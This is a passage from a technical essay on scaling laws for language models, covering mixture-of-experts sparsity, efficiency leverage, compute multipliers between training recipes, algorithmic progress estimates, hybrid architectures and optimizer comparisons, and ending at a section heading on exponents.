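Inactive parameters add no operations, so the N in C ≈ 6ND is the number of active parameters. Kimi K2 has 32.6 billion active parameters and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3.0 × 10²⁴ operations. Using its 1.04 trillion total parameters instead would overstate the compute by a factor of 32.

Choosing which parameters to count is harder in the loss formula. With Besiroglu's constants, the predicted loss for a model of K2's size is 1.955 if N is the number of active parameters and 1.880 if it is the total. A dense model would need about 80 times as much compute to reach the second loss as the first. Neither count is right, because extra experts do lower the loss, but a parameter that only a few tokens use contributes less than one that every token uses.

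Even specialists confuse total and active parameters. Krajewski and colleagues define the N in their law as total parameters, but *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) describes it as active parameters. The published losses confirm that N is the total count. Krajewski and colleagues list a loss of 2.08 for a model with 7 billion active and about 300 billion total parameters, trained on 138 billion tokens. Their formula gives 2.06 with the total count and 2.54 with the active count.

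### The laws from 2022 to early 2025

In *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* (Clark, de las Casas and colleagues, 2022), the number of experts M enters alongside the active parameters:

log L = a log N_act + b log M + c × log N_act × log M + d

The full version replaces M with an adjusted count that levels off when there are very few or very many experts. Clark and colleagues fitted the law to 168 models with up to 512 experts and 200 billion total parameters, using three routing methods. The constant c was positive for all three, so extra experts help less as the model grows. With the published constants for the best method, 64 experts make a model with a billion active parameters as good as a dense model with about three times that many parameters. At 100 billion active parameters, the ratio falls to 1.5, and the predicted benefit disappears at 937 billion.

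However, each of the 168 models was trained on 130 billion tokens, which would be 0.14 tokens per parameter for a model at the predicted cutoff. Clark and colleagues expected the cutoff to rise with more tokens, so later researchers varied the training length.

Krajewski and colleagues trained more than 100 models with 129 million to 3.7 billion total parameters on 16 to 130 billion tokens. They kept the expert layers at 64 times the size of an ordinary feed-forward layer and varied the granularity G from 1 to 16. Their law is

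L = E + (A + g/G^γ)/N_total^α + B/D^β

Higher granularity lowers the coefficient of the model-size term but doesn't change the exponents. Switching from dense to mixture-of-experts models does change them, lowering the exponent on model size, α, from 0.126 to 0.115 and raising the exponent on training data, β, from 0.127 to 0.147. Under these fits, a mixture-of-experts model trained with 10²⁰ operations should match a dense model trained with 20 times as many, and the factor passes 40 at 10²⁵.

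The second figure deserves little weight. The largest model had fewer than 90 million active parameters, so 10²⁵ operations is more than 100,000 times the compute of any run in the fit. The factor is also sensitive to rounding in the constants. With the printed values, it is about 19 at 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations and only 26 at 5.7 × 10²⁴.

Krajewski and colleagues attribute Clark's opposite result to the fixed training length, arguing that dense models perform better than mixture-of-experts models when both are badly undertrained. Their own constants don't reproduce this. At 130 billion tokens, the data term is 0.72 for mixture-of-experts models and 1.04 for dense ones, so the formula predicts a lower loss for mixture-of-experts models at any size. The fixed length is still the most likely reason for Clark's cutoff, because two later studies found that mixture-of-experts models need more tokens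 than dense ones to perform their best.

Abnar and colleagues put sparsity, S, directly into the law:

L = E + A/N_total^α + B/D^β + c/(1 − S)^λ + d/((1 − S)^δ × N_total^γ)

They fitted it to compute-optimal models and held out those with 98 percent sparsity as a test. The fitted λ is negative, so the fourth term falls as the model gets sparser. That term doesn't depend on the size of the model or the data, which implies that a sparser model has a lower floor on its loss. This is hard to accept if the floor is the uncertainty in the text itself, and Krajewski and colleagues exclude it for that reason.

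The measurements are more useful than the formula. At every compute budget, sparser models with more total parameters reached a lower loss, and loss fell with sparsity at about the same rate at small and large budgets. If total size is fixed, though, there is a best level of sparsity, because making the model sparser leaves it with fewer active parameters.

Abnar and colleagues also found that models with equal loss can differ in ability. At the same pretraining loss, sparser models did worse than denser ones on reading comprehension, but about equally well on language understanding and world knowledge. The researchers suspect this is because sparser models use less computation per token.

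Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025), in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, let the number of experts change everything except the floor. With positive exponents, their law is

L = E + A × M^δ/N_act^(α + γ ln M) + B × M^ω/D^(β + ζ ln M)

where M is adjusted as in Clark's law. They fitted it to more than 280 models, including dense ones, with up to 2.7 billion active and 5 billion total parameters. On the 30 runs with the lowest loss, which they had held out, the typical error was 0.004 nats. They also lowered the learning rate as the number of experts rose, since a rule tuned without regard to experts did noticeably worse at 32 experts.

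The compute-optimal models under this law are as follows.

| Operations | Experts | Active parameters | Tokens | Tokens per active parameter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10²⁰ | 1 (dense) | 1.7 billion | 9.7 billion | 6 |
| 10²⁰ | 32 | 0.67 billion | 24.9 billion | 37 |
| 10²² | 1 (dense) | 18.8 billion | 88.6 billion | 5 |
| 10²² | 32 | 12.2 billion | 136.9 billion | 11 |

The best number of active parameters grows with training compute C as C^0.52 for dense models and C^0.63 for models with 32 experts. Two labs training on the same text could therefore also get different allocation exponents because their models differ in sparsity.

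Memory limits how many experts are worth using. On a single 80-gigabyte processor, the best number of experts falls from at least 32 at 10²¹ operations to 16 at 10²², 8 at 10²³ and 1 at 10²⁴, because a lab with more compute but the same memory gets a lower loss by making more of its parameters active. But experts can lower the loss even when memory is scarce. Ludziejewski and colleagues trained a dense model and two mixture-of-experts models with the same compute and 1.1 billion total parameters each. Both mixture-of-experts models reached a lower loss than the dense one because they needed fewer operations per token and so could train on more tokens.

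### Efficiency leverage

Tian and colleagues, who work at Ant Group, model the compute saved instead of the loss. They define efficiency leverage as

leverage = C_dense / C_MoE

where the two amounts of compute are what the dense and the mixture-of-experts architecture need to reach the same loss, each at its best for its budget. This is a compute multiplier with a dense model as the baseline. A leverage of 2 means that the mixture-of-experts model needs half the compute.

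They trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters, in three stages. First, they searched for the best learning rate and batch size at compute budgets between 3 × 10¹⁷ and 3 × 10²⁰ operations. At large budgets, mixture-of-experts models trained best with bigger batches and a slightly lower learning rate, because each expert learns from only part of a batch. Next, they measured how best to divide compute between model size and data. At 10²⁰ operations, the best mixture-of-experts model trained on 1.5 times as many tokens as the best dense one. Finally, they varied one architectural feature at a time, at budgets up to 3 × 10²⁰ operations, and trained each model on more than three times its optimal number of tokens to match common practice.

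The activation ratio, the share of experts active for each token, mattered most. With compute per token held constant, loss fell steadily as the ratio dropped from 100 percent to 0.8 percent. Loss was lowest at a granularity of about 12 and rose when experts were finer than that. Krajewski and colleagues had found that finer was almost always better, but their main experiments stopped at a granularity of 16, which is only 8 on Tian's scale. Other choices made little difference. One shared expert, which processes every token, was usually enough.

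Tian and colleagues combine these results in one formula. With their fitted constants, it is

leverage = (r + 0.0163)^(1.23 − 0.0761 log₁₀ C − 0.117 log₂ G + 0.0167 (log₂ G)²)

where r is the activation ratio. The paper doesn't specify the bases of the logarithms, but these reproduce its main prediction: at 10²² operations, a model with an activation ratio of 3.1 percent and a granularity of 12 should have a leverage of more than 7. The formula gives 7.2. With a granularity of 2, it would give 5.3.

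To test the prediction, the team trained Ling-mini-beta, which has 17.5 billion total and 0.85 billion active parameters, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. The dense run used about 7.1 times as much compute. The final losses differed by less than 0.01, and the paper is inconsistent about which was lower. With Besiroglu's constants, a difference of 0.01 in either direction would put the leverage between 6.2 and 8.3. The formula gives 6.5 at Ling-mini-beta's actual budget of about 5 × 10²¹ operations. That is within the range, so the prediction holds up well at 17 times the largest budget in the architecture experiments.

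The test departs from the definition of leverage because both models trained far beyond their compute-optimal token counts, with about 160 tokens per active parameter for the dense model and 1,170 for the pilot. It therefore measures the saving between two overtrained models, which is closer to what labs do, rather than between two compute-optimal ones. The pilot's average benchmark score was slightly higher, 45.5 against 44.0, and it did better on reading comprehension, contrary to what Abnar's results would suggest. But it scored 35.7 against 48.0 on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

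### Kimi K2's sparsity

Kimi K2 includes results that can be used to check the formula on another lab's models. Kimi Team trained small models with 8 active experts and one shared expert, and varied the total number of experts. A model with a sparsity of 48 reached a validation loss of 1.5 with 1.69 times less compute than one with a sparsity of 8. The next table compares this and two similar results with what Tian's formula predicts at 3 × 10²⁰ operations, assuming experts of the same relative width as in the final K2.

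| Comparison with sparsity 48 | Kimi's measured saving | Saving from Tian's formula |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sparsity 8 | 1.69 | 2.0 |
| Sparsity 16 | 1.39 | 1.5 |
| Sparsity 32 | 1.15 | 1.14 |

The agreement is good, considering that the labs used different data and optimizers. The formula overestimates the saving from moderate sparsity but is almost exactly right for the last step. The last step matters most at the frontier, since DeepSeek-V3, the open model whose design K2 largely follows, has a sparsity of 32.

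Kimi Team chose 384 experts with 8 active, compared with DeepSeek-V3's 256 with 8 active. Total parameters rose from 671 billion to 1.04 trillion, while active parameters fell from 37 billion to 32.6 billion. The team also halved the number of attention heads, the parallel units within an attention layer, from 128 to 64. In its experiments, doubling the heads lowered the loss by 0.5 to 1.2 percent. But with a context of 128,000 tokens, using 128 heads instead of 64 would have raised the compute needed to run the model by 83 percent, so the team accepted a slightly higher pretraining loss.

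The same goes for sparsity. Kimi Team found that the loss was still falling at a sparsity of 64, but settled on 48 because more experts make the training system more complex.

### When fewer operations take longer

Sarkar and colleagues at Amazon turn this kind of judgment into a calculation. They fitted a scaling law to models with 104 million to 2.7 billion active parameters and up to 79 billion total. For a fixed number of operations, loss kept falling as models became sparser, up to the sparsest in the data. For a budget of 3.3 × 10²¹ operations, the law therefore predicts the lowest loss at the highest sparsity allowed, 98.5 percent.

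The number of useful operations a cluster performs per hour depends on the model it is training. Utilization is the share of the processors' peak speed that goes into operations the model mathematically requires. Very sparse models tend to have low utilization because the processors spend time sending tokens to experts on other machines and waiting for results. If a sparser design needs 20 percent fewer operations but the cluster performs 30 percent fewer useful operations per hour, training takes 14 percent longer.

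The resulting budget is

deliverable operations = peak speed × number of processors × time × utilization × share of time spent training

Sarkar and colleagues combine the scaling law with a model of the hardware to find the design with the lowest predicted loss within this budget. In their example, a lab has four machines with Nvidia B200 processors for five days. Beyond a sparsity of 96 percent, the cluster can't perform the 3.3 × 10²¹ operations the first recommendation assumed in that time. The best design is less sparse, with a predicted loss 0.031 nats lower than that of the sparsest design trained on the same cluster for the same time.

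The hardware model's utilization estimates were off by less than 15 percent on average. In test runs with up to 250 billion total parameters, ranking the designs by operations gave a different order than ranking them by hardware time, as predicted. A forecaster who knows only a lab's operation count can therefore misjudge which design was the better use of the hardware. Two labs with the same knowledge but different clusters should choose different sparsity levels, and their loss curves would have different coefficients as a result.

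### Does the advantage grow with compute?

If a mixture-of-experts model always needs a seventh of the compute of a dense one, sparsity changes only a constant, and the two curves are parallel on a log-log plot. But in Tian's formula, the leverage of the recommended design rises by 26 percent with every tenfold increase in compute, so its loss falls with an exponent about 10 percent higher than a dense model's.

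A theoretical analysis points to parallel curves. Zoubeirou a Mayaki (2026), in *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers*, derives an upper bound on the error of such models in learning a smooth function from n examples. In simplified form, the bound is

error ≲ N_act^(−2s/d) + N_act/n + (k/n) × log(eM/k)

where s is the smoothness of the function, d is the number of dimensions in which the data really varies and k is the number of active experts. The first two terms are the same as for a dense network with N_act parameters, so the exponents are too. The number of experts M appears only inside a logarithm, as a cost. Going from 64 to 384 experts with 8 active increases that cost by 58 percent.

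An upper bound limits how large the error can be, but the error may fall faster than the bound does, since experts can specialize in ways that a worst-case analysis leaves out. In Zoubeirou a Mayaki's own small experiments with 4 active experts, increasing the total from 16 to 64 lowered the loss from 2.73 to 2.37, although the routing cost in the bound went up. The analysis also assumes squared error instead of the log loss of language models. The analysis is compatible with a fixed advantage but gives little reason to reject a growing one.

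The evidence for growth comes from several groups, but mostly from small runs.

| Study | Training tokens | Compute advantage at larger scale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clark and colleagues | Fixed at 130 billion | Shrinks |
| Krajewski and colleagues | Varied | Grows |
| Abnar and colleagues | Adjusted to each budget | Drop in loss stays about the same |
| Ludziejewski and colleagues | Varied | Grows |
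| Tian and colleagues | Adjusted to each budget | Grows |

Abnar's result also implies that the compute advantage grows with scale, because the dense curve flattens. With Besiroglu's constants, a dense model needs 1.5 times the compute to lower its loss by 0.05 nats starting from 10²⁰ operations, and 11 times starting from 10²⁴. The drop can't stay constant forever, since it would eventually take the loss below the floor.

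Tian and colleagues fitted their loss curves without a floor, but this probably didn't create the growth in leverage. Mixture-of-experts models have lower losses than dense models, so they are closer to any floor the two share. Such a floor would flatten their curve more than the dense one and make the leverage appear to shrink.

A more serious alternative is that uneven routing or poor settings hurt small mixture-of-experts models more than large ones, in which case the leverage would rise for a while and then level off. The architecture experiments cover only a hundredfold range of compute, over which the formula's leverage rises by a factor of 1.6, and either explanation could produce that rise. Ling-mini-beta favors continued growth, because its leverage of 6.2 to 8.3 is above the 4.9 that the formula gives for the same design at 3 × 10²⁰ operations. But this result comes from a single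 pair of runs, and nothing comparable tests the formula at 10²⁴ operations.

The two possibilities can serve as a range for the reference run. A mixture-of-experts version with an activation ratio of 3.1 percent and a granularity of 12 would have a leverage of 11.5 if leverage keeps growing, or 5.1 if it stopped growing at 3 × 10²⁰ operations. With Besiroglu's constants for the dense curve, the predicted loss is 1.909 at the higher leverage and 1.924 at the lower, compared with 1.960 for the dense model.

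The sparse version would also need more text. Extending Tian's allocation fits to 10²⁴ operations gives about twice as many tokens as for a dense model, so a lab with 500 billion unique tokens would have to repeat them about seven times instead of 3.5. In Ludziejewski's table, by contrast, the ratio of sparse to dense tokens falls as compute grows, from 2.6 at 10²⁰ operations to 1.5 at 10²².

The disagreement about growth matters most when one of the models is dense. Two sparse models have nearly equal exponents. According to Tian's formula, the advantage of K2's sparsity over DeepSeek-V3's increases by only about 2 percent with each tenfold increase in compute.

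## Comparing two training recipes by compute

Efficiency leverage, which compares a sparse model with a dense one, is one kind of compute multiplier. The same calculation can compare any two training recipes, whether they differ in architecture, optimizer or every respect. It converts a difference in loss into a ratio of compute budgets, and at large scale any error in the loss produces a larger error in that ratio.

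### Reading a multiplier off two curves

Suppose a lab wants to know how much compute a new recipe saves. It trains the old and new recipes at several sizes, tunes the settings of each, and fits a curve to each recipe's lowest losses. It then picks a target loss L and finds the compute at which each curve reaches it:

multiplier = C_old(L) / C_new(L)

The target should be a loss that both sets of runs actually reached, so that the lab only has to interpolate.

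Whether the result applies at other scales depends on the shape of the curves. Suppose each recipe follows L = E + K/C^γ, with the same floor E. If the exponents are equal too, the multiplier is (K_old/K_new)^(1/γ). Compute doesn't appear in this expression, so the curves are parallel and a saving measured in small runs holds in large ones. If the exponents differ, the multiplier is

(K_old/K_new)^(1/γ_new) × C_old^(1 − γ_old/γ_new)

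and changes with every increase in compute. Exponents of 0.15 and 0.16 would be hard to tell apart in most experiments, but they turn a multiplier of 2 into 3.6 after a ten-thousandfold increase in compute. Different floors have an even larger effect in the end, because the recipe with the higher floor can never reach some of the losses that the other can.

### Small gaps in loss, large multipliers

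With Besiroglu's constants, the best loss for a budget of C operations is

L = 1.817 + 0.1425 × (10²⁴/C)^0.178

The reference run ends at a loss of 1.960 nats. Ten times the compute, or a recipe with a multiplier of 10, would lower the loss to 1.912, a drop of only 0.048 nats. A multiplier of 2 would lower it by 0.017 nats.

Suppose a new recipe has a true multiplier of 2, but the lab's measurement of the gap is off by 0.01 nats, about half a percent of the loss. At 10²⁴ operations, the lab would get a multiplier from 1.3 to 3.2. At 10²⁰ operations, where the loss is still falling quickly, the same error would give 1.8 to 2.2. Imperfect tuning can easily cause errors of this size. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025), a large comparison of optimizers, treats settings as near-optimal if the loss is within 0.0064 of the best one found. That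 tolerance is reasonable for the paper's small models, but at the reference run it would correspond to a factor of 1.3 in compute.

The assumed floor matters just as much. The table shows how much extra compute the old recipe would need to close a gap of 0.048 nats at 10²⁴ operations, according to three curves for that recipe. The curve without a floor passes through the refit's losses at 10²⁰ and 10²¹ operations.

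| Curve for the old recipe | Floor | Loss at 10²⁴ operations | Multiplier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Power law without a floor | 0 | 1.70 | 1.9 |
| Hoffmann, as printed | 1.69 | 1.91 | 4.9 |
| Besiroglu's refit | 1.82 | 1.96 | 10 |

A higher floor leaves less loss to remove, so the same gap in loss is a larger share of it. Rules of thumb from fits without a floor can therefore mislead. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) warn that a 2 percent change in loss can mean a 40 percent change in estimated compute, assuming an exponent of 0.05 and no floor. Under the refit, lowering the reference run's loss by 2 percent takes six times the compute.

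### Where a 22,000-fold gain came from

Multipliers are also the usual measure of progress in algorithms. Using data from hundreds of published language models, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given performance fell by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce that factor by measuring the innovations themselves.

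They began with ablations, experiments that replace one component of a model and measure how much worse it performs. Starting from a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, they measured how much more compute each altered model needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest loss that every variant reached.

| Newer choice | Older choice | Multiplier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normalizing before each layer | Normalizing after it | 1.87 |
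| AdamW optimizer | Plain gradient descent (SGD) | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding | Sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU activation function | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm normalization | LayerNorm normalization | 1.09 |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Two older schedules | Below 1.05 |

The combined gain was smaller than the product of the separate gains. Gundlach and colleagues compared the modern Transformer with the LSTM, a network that reads text one token at a time and was the standard design before the Transformer. Multiplying the separate estimates predicts that the Transformer should need 21.7 times less compute, but the measured figure was 7.9. They also built a "Retro" Transformer with four older components. The modern version should have needed 3.55 times less compute than the Retro one, but the measured figure was only 1.33. They suspect that components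 are adapted to one another, so an old component does more harm in a modern model than it did in the older model it came from.

The size of the shortfall is uncertain because the measured figures come from fitted curves, and individual training runs give 2.7 instead of 1.33 for the Retro Transformer and 5.9 instead of 7.9 for the LSTM. The separate estimates overstate the combined gain by either measure, but the overstatement could be modest for the four newer components.

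Adding generous estimates from other research for sparse models, tokenizers and better data brings the total to about 76, which is still nearly 300 times too small. Gundlach and colleagues therefore tested whether some gains grow with scale. They trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million. They then subtracted a floor of 1.9 from the best losses and fitted a power law in compute to the results.

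| Design | Exponent |
| --- | --- |
| Modern Transformer | 0.093 |
| Retro Transformer | 0.089 |
| LSTM | 0.067 |

The LSTM's curve is clearly flatter than the Transformers' curves. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to reach a loss of 3.4 above the floor, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. The two Transformers have nearly parallel curves, as do Transformers trained with AdamW and with SGD.

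Extending the curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, gives a total multiplier of 3,360. Replacing the LSTM with a Transformer sized by Kaplan's rule contributes a factor of 352, switching to Chinchilla's split of parameters and tokens contributes 3.7, and everything else contributes 2.6. The total is within a factor of 6.5 of the estimate by Ho and colleagues, though Whitfill argued in a 2025 critique that correcting for selection bias could lower their estimate about tenfold.

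The total is much less certain than the ablations. By the 6ND rule, the largest Transformer used about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations, so the extrapolation extends to more than 60,000 times that much compute. The smallest models consist almost entirely of embeddings, and such models have distorted exponents before. Changing the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25 percent in either direction, while keeping the curve on the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations, gives totals from 485 to 35,860. The published confidence intervals for the exponents, at most ±0.001, reflect only the scatter around the fitted lines, not the effects of tuning.

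The factor of 3.7 also depends on the choice of constants. Gundlach and colleagues used the ones printed in Hoffmann's paper, while Besiroglu's refit gives a factor of about 2.3 for the same budget. For the reference run, Hoffmann's constants give a factor of about 18, compared with eight under Besiroglu's refit.

A multiplier that changes with scale also depends on which recipe's budget you hold fixed. With the published constants, a modern Transformer needs about 1/370 of the compute to match an LSTM trained with 1.3 × 10²² operations. If the Transformer has that budget instead, an LSTM needs about 3,600 times as much compute to match it. The published total appears to hold the Transformer's budget fixed.

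The choice of baseline can determine whether there appears to be any progress. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger sparse Transformers, assuming that sparsity gives a constant twofold gain. The multiplier grows by about 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs, but doesn't grow at all when measured against dense Transformers. Since frontier labs no longer train LSTMs, the comparison between the two Transformers is more relevant to how current recipes might differ. If the difference between their exponents, 0.093 and 0.089, is real, the multiplier would still grow by about 10 percent with each tenfold increase in compute.

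### Hybrid models and the problem of free exponents

*Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares two modern architectures at much larger scale. One is the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3, an ordinary Transformer. The other is a hybrid that replaces three quarters of Olmo 3's attention layers with recurrent layers, which carry forward a fixed-size summary. The team trained both designs at seven sizes, from 60 million to a billion parameters, with the same data and optimizer settings. They got five measurements from one long run at each size by lowering the learning rate to zero at five points, from 10 to 160 tokens per parameter.

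They fitted Hoffmann's law to each design twice, first with all five constants free and then with both exponents fixed at 0.22. The table gives 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

| | Transformer, free | Hybrid, free | Transformer, fixed | Hybrid, fixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| E | 1.65 (1.11–1.87) | 1.60 (1.25–1.72) | 1.55 (1.52–1.58) | 1.58 (1.56–1.59) |
| A | 109 (21–449) | 71 (25–145) | 66.6 (61.9–69.4) | 65.1 (62.8–67.3) |
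| α | 0.25 (0.14–0.34) | 0.23 (0.15–0.27) | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| B | 83 (30–495) | 82 (37–220) | 94.9 (89.3–101.4) | 83.7 (79.9–87.0) |
| β | 0.21 (0.15–0.30) | 0.22 (0.18–0.27) | 0.22 | 0.22 |

When all the constants are fitted freely, every interval for the hybrid overlaps the Transformer's, even though both fits explain more than 99.7 percent of the variation in loss. The intervals are wide because changes in some constants can offset a change in another, as in the Chinchilla data. Fixing the exponents narrows the intervals enough to show that the data coefficient B is 12 percent lower for the hybrid. With an exponent of 0.22, that reduction is equivalent to training on about 1.8 times as much data.

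But the fixed fit cannot show that the exponents are equal, because it requires them to be. Overlapping intervals are weak evidence, since they would also overlap if the true exponents were 0.20 and 0.24. Merrill and colleagues do have a theoretical reason to expect equal exponents. In their model, a network learns many separate skills from text, and the exponent depends on how common each skill is in the data. A more expressive architecture learns some skills from fewer examples, which lowers the coefficient but does not change the exponent.

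Even when the exponents are equal, the compute multiplier can change with scale if the floors differ. The fixed fit gives the hybrid a slightly higher floor, so its multiplier falls from about 1.6 at 10²⁰ operations to 1.1 or less at 10²⁴. Under the free fit, the hybrid's saving in tokens instead grows from 1.3-fold at a billion parameters to 1.9-fold at 70 billion, although the interval for the latter runs from 0.71 to 5.81. The two forecasts differ mainly because of small differences in floors that the experiments could not measure.

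The team's full-size runs are better evidence. A 7-billion-parameter hybrid matched Olmo 3 7B's final loss on web text after training on 35 percent fewer tokens. That is a multiplier of about 1.5 at roughly 2.5 × 10²³ operations. The advantage is therefore unlikely to vanish by 10²⁴ operations, but this is only one pair of runs, and their training settings differed slightly.

### Do newer optimizers keep their advantage?

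AdamW, long the standard optimizer, adjusts the size of the update separately for each parameter. Muon adjusts the update to a whole weight matrix at once, evening it out so that a few strong directions do not dominate. A related method, SOAP, also uses the matrix structure but keeps more of AdamW's method. The developers of Kimi K2 reported in 2025 that Muon needed about half as much compute as AdamW, and they trained K2 with a version of Muon. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) lists GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 as later models trained with Muon.

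Wen and colleagues suspected that weak baselines explained many such gains. Tuning only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe made a 100-million-parameter model train up to twice as fast. They therefore tuned eleven optimizers separately and measured each one's gain by how many tokens AdamW would have needed to match its loss at the same model size. For Muon and SOAP, AdamW would have needed up to 1.4 times as many tokens in small models, but only about 1.1 times as many at 1.2 billion parameters. A law fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters and 20 tokens per parameter.

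Qiu and colleagues used nearly the same model shapes and got a steady gain of about 1.4 from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They tuned each optimizer on the smallest model, then adjusted the learning rate and weight decay by formula as the models grew wider. When they instead scaled Muon's settings by a rule that works for AdamW, the gain fell below 1.1 at 1.4 billion parameters.

This could explain the decline that Wen and colleagues saw. For models too large to tune fully, they rescaled AdamW's weight decay but treated only the learning rate as important for Muon. They also ran a full search to check their predicted settings at 1.2 billion parameters for AdamW, but not for Muon. However, they trained those models on up to 160 tokens per parameter, compared with 20 in Qiu's experiments, so tuning may not fully explain the decline.

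Results from much larger runs are evidence against a decline to zero. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) trained dense models with 8 billion parameters and sparse models with up to 72 billion total parameters, on datasets of one and three trillion tokens. Muon and SOAP consistently beat AdamW, partly because AdamW got worse at very large batch sizes of up to 100 million tokens. Handling large batches well is useful to a lab that spreads training over many processors, but it makes the result hard to compare with gains measured at small batch sizes.

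*Muon* (2025) reports that the Muon optimizer needed 48 to 52 percent of AdamW's compute, and that the saving increased slightly with model size. However, the experiment scaled Muon's updates to match AdamW's so that both could use the same settings, a kind of shortcut that Wen and colleagues found unreliable.

Fitting a separate law to each optimizer does not resolve the disagreement. Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers*, tried this with more than 250 runs of up to 1.5 billion parameters. AdamW's coefficient A came out at 4,966, with a standard deviation of 4,612 when they left out one run at a time. They then gave all optimizers AdamW's constants and fitted only two factors for each:

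L = E + A/(ρ_N × N)^α + B/(ρ_D × D)^β

Here ρ_N and ρ_D are the factors by which the optimizer makes the model and the data seem larger. Since compute is proportional to N times D, the product ρ_N ρ_D is the compute multiplier for a lab that splits its budget optimally. For Muon this multiplier is 2.0 on one combination of architecture and data and 1.4 on another, so both of the commonly reported gains could be right for their own setups.

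This shared law predicted the loss of the largest models with less than half the error of the separate fits, but it fitted Muon's runs several times worse. It also assumes that the gain is the same at every scale, so it can't show whether the gain shrinks.

Muon's advantage is smaller when measured by training time instead of operations. When Volkova and colleagues replaced tokens with running time in the scaling law, Muon's factor for time was 1.01, though its factor for model size rose to 1.22. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 paired comparisons with equal data, but AdamW was ahead on language models with equal training time. The optimizer step took over half of the training time with the standard Muon code. Wen and colleagues put the extra time at under 10 percent with a good implementation, so AdamW's lead probably reflects the standard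 code more than what a frontier lab would see.

*Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) gives the most precise recent estimate of Muon's multiplier, 1.55, with a confidence interval of 1.49 to 1.63. The fit assumes a floor of zero, but this matters little because the target loss of 2.635 is within the measured range. The interval applies only at that loss and cannot safely be applied to a frontier run.

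For the reference run, a multiplier of 1.1 would lower the loss by 0.002 nats, and a multiplier of 1.4 would lower it by 0.008 nats. A forecaster could ignore the difference between these reductions, but a multiplier of 1.4 would let the lab reach the same loss with 29 percent less compute.

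## Whether published fits share the same exponents

A compute multiplier between two labs can stay the same at every scale only if their laws have the same exponents. Published values of the data exponent β range from 0.095 to 0.40, but much of this spread comes from differences in how researchers fitted their formulas. If the spread reflected real differences in how loss falls with data, it would rule out any shared law.

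### Exponents for the loss

The table lists fits that give their constants. Standard errors follow the ± sign, and brackets hold 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Fit | Training text | Models | Floor E | α (model size) | β (data) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kaplan and colleagues, OpenAI, 2020 | Web pages | 768 to 1.5B parameters, without embeddings | None | 0.076 | 0.095 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, DeepMind, 2022 | Web pages, books, news and code | 70M to 16B, all parameters | 1.69 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
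| Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | Hoffmann's runs | Hoffmann's runs | 1.82 | 0.35 ± 0.02 | 0.37 ± 0.02 |
| Krajewski and colleagues, 2024 | Web pages | 129M to 3.7B total parameters, mixture-of-experts | 0.47 | 0.115 | 0.147 |
| Subramanyam and colleagues, 2025 | Web pages | One eight-layer model | 3.44 | Not fitted | 0.40 |
| Merrill and colleagues, 2026, Transformer | Olmo 3 mixture | 60M to 1B, exact count | 1.65 | 0.25 (0.14–0.34) | 0.21 (0.15–0.30) |
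| Liu and Gore, 2026 | Farseer mixture | 324 runs of the Farseer grid | Fitted | 0.30 ± 0.01 | 0.349 ± 0.009 |

Kaplan's exponents are the lowest, mostly because his formula has no floor. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) found that leaving out the floor can easily make an exponent less than half its proper size.

Setting the floor even slightly too low also lowers the fitted exponent. In Besiroglu's refit, the floor is 1.82 and the data term falls with an exponent of 0.37. If the floor were set at 1.69 instead, the refit's losses at 5 billion and 500 billion tokens would give an exponent of about 0.24. A floor of 1.5 would give 0.16. Krajewski's low exponents come with a floor of 0.47, so they may describe much the same curve as the higher exponents in other rows.

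Fitting error can't explain every difference. The interval for β in the Olmo experiments ends at 0.30, while Besiroglu's runs from about 0.33 to 0.41. The intervals for α overlap. The gap in β is the clearest disagreement in the table between two fits that both include a realistic floor, but it doesn't prove that the two recipes scale differently, because published errors leave out the effects of tuning, the choice of test text and the formula itself. Hoffmann's unrounded β and Besiroglu's are four standard errors apart even though they come from the same training runs.

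The Olmo law was also tested at larger scale, where it predicted losses of 2.16 for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 and 2.05 for the 32-billion-parameter one. The measured losses were 2.17 and 2.02, so loss fell by 0.15 between the two models instead of the predicted 0.11. The larger drop could mean that the true α is higher than 0.25, or it could come from the large runs' different learning-rate schedules.

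Architecture seems to have little effect on the exponents in these fits. Merrill and colleagues also trained a purely recurrent model on the same text and got a β of 0.227, compared with 0.213 for the Transformer and 0.219 for the hybrid. The values of α were further apart, at 0.183, 0.252 and 0.226 in the same order, but the researchers could not distinguish them statistically.

### Exponents for splitting compute

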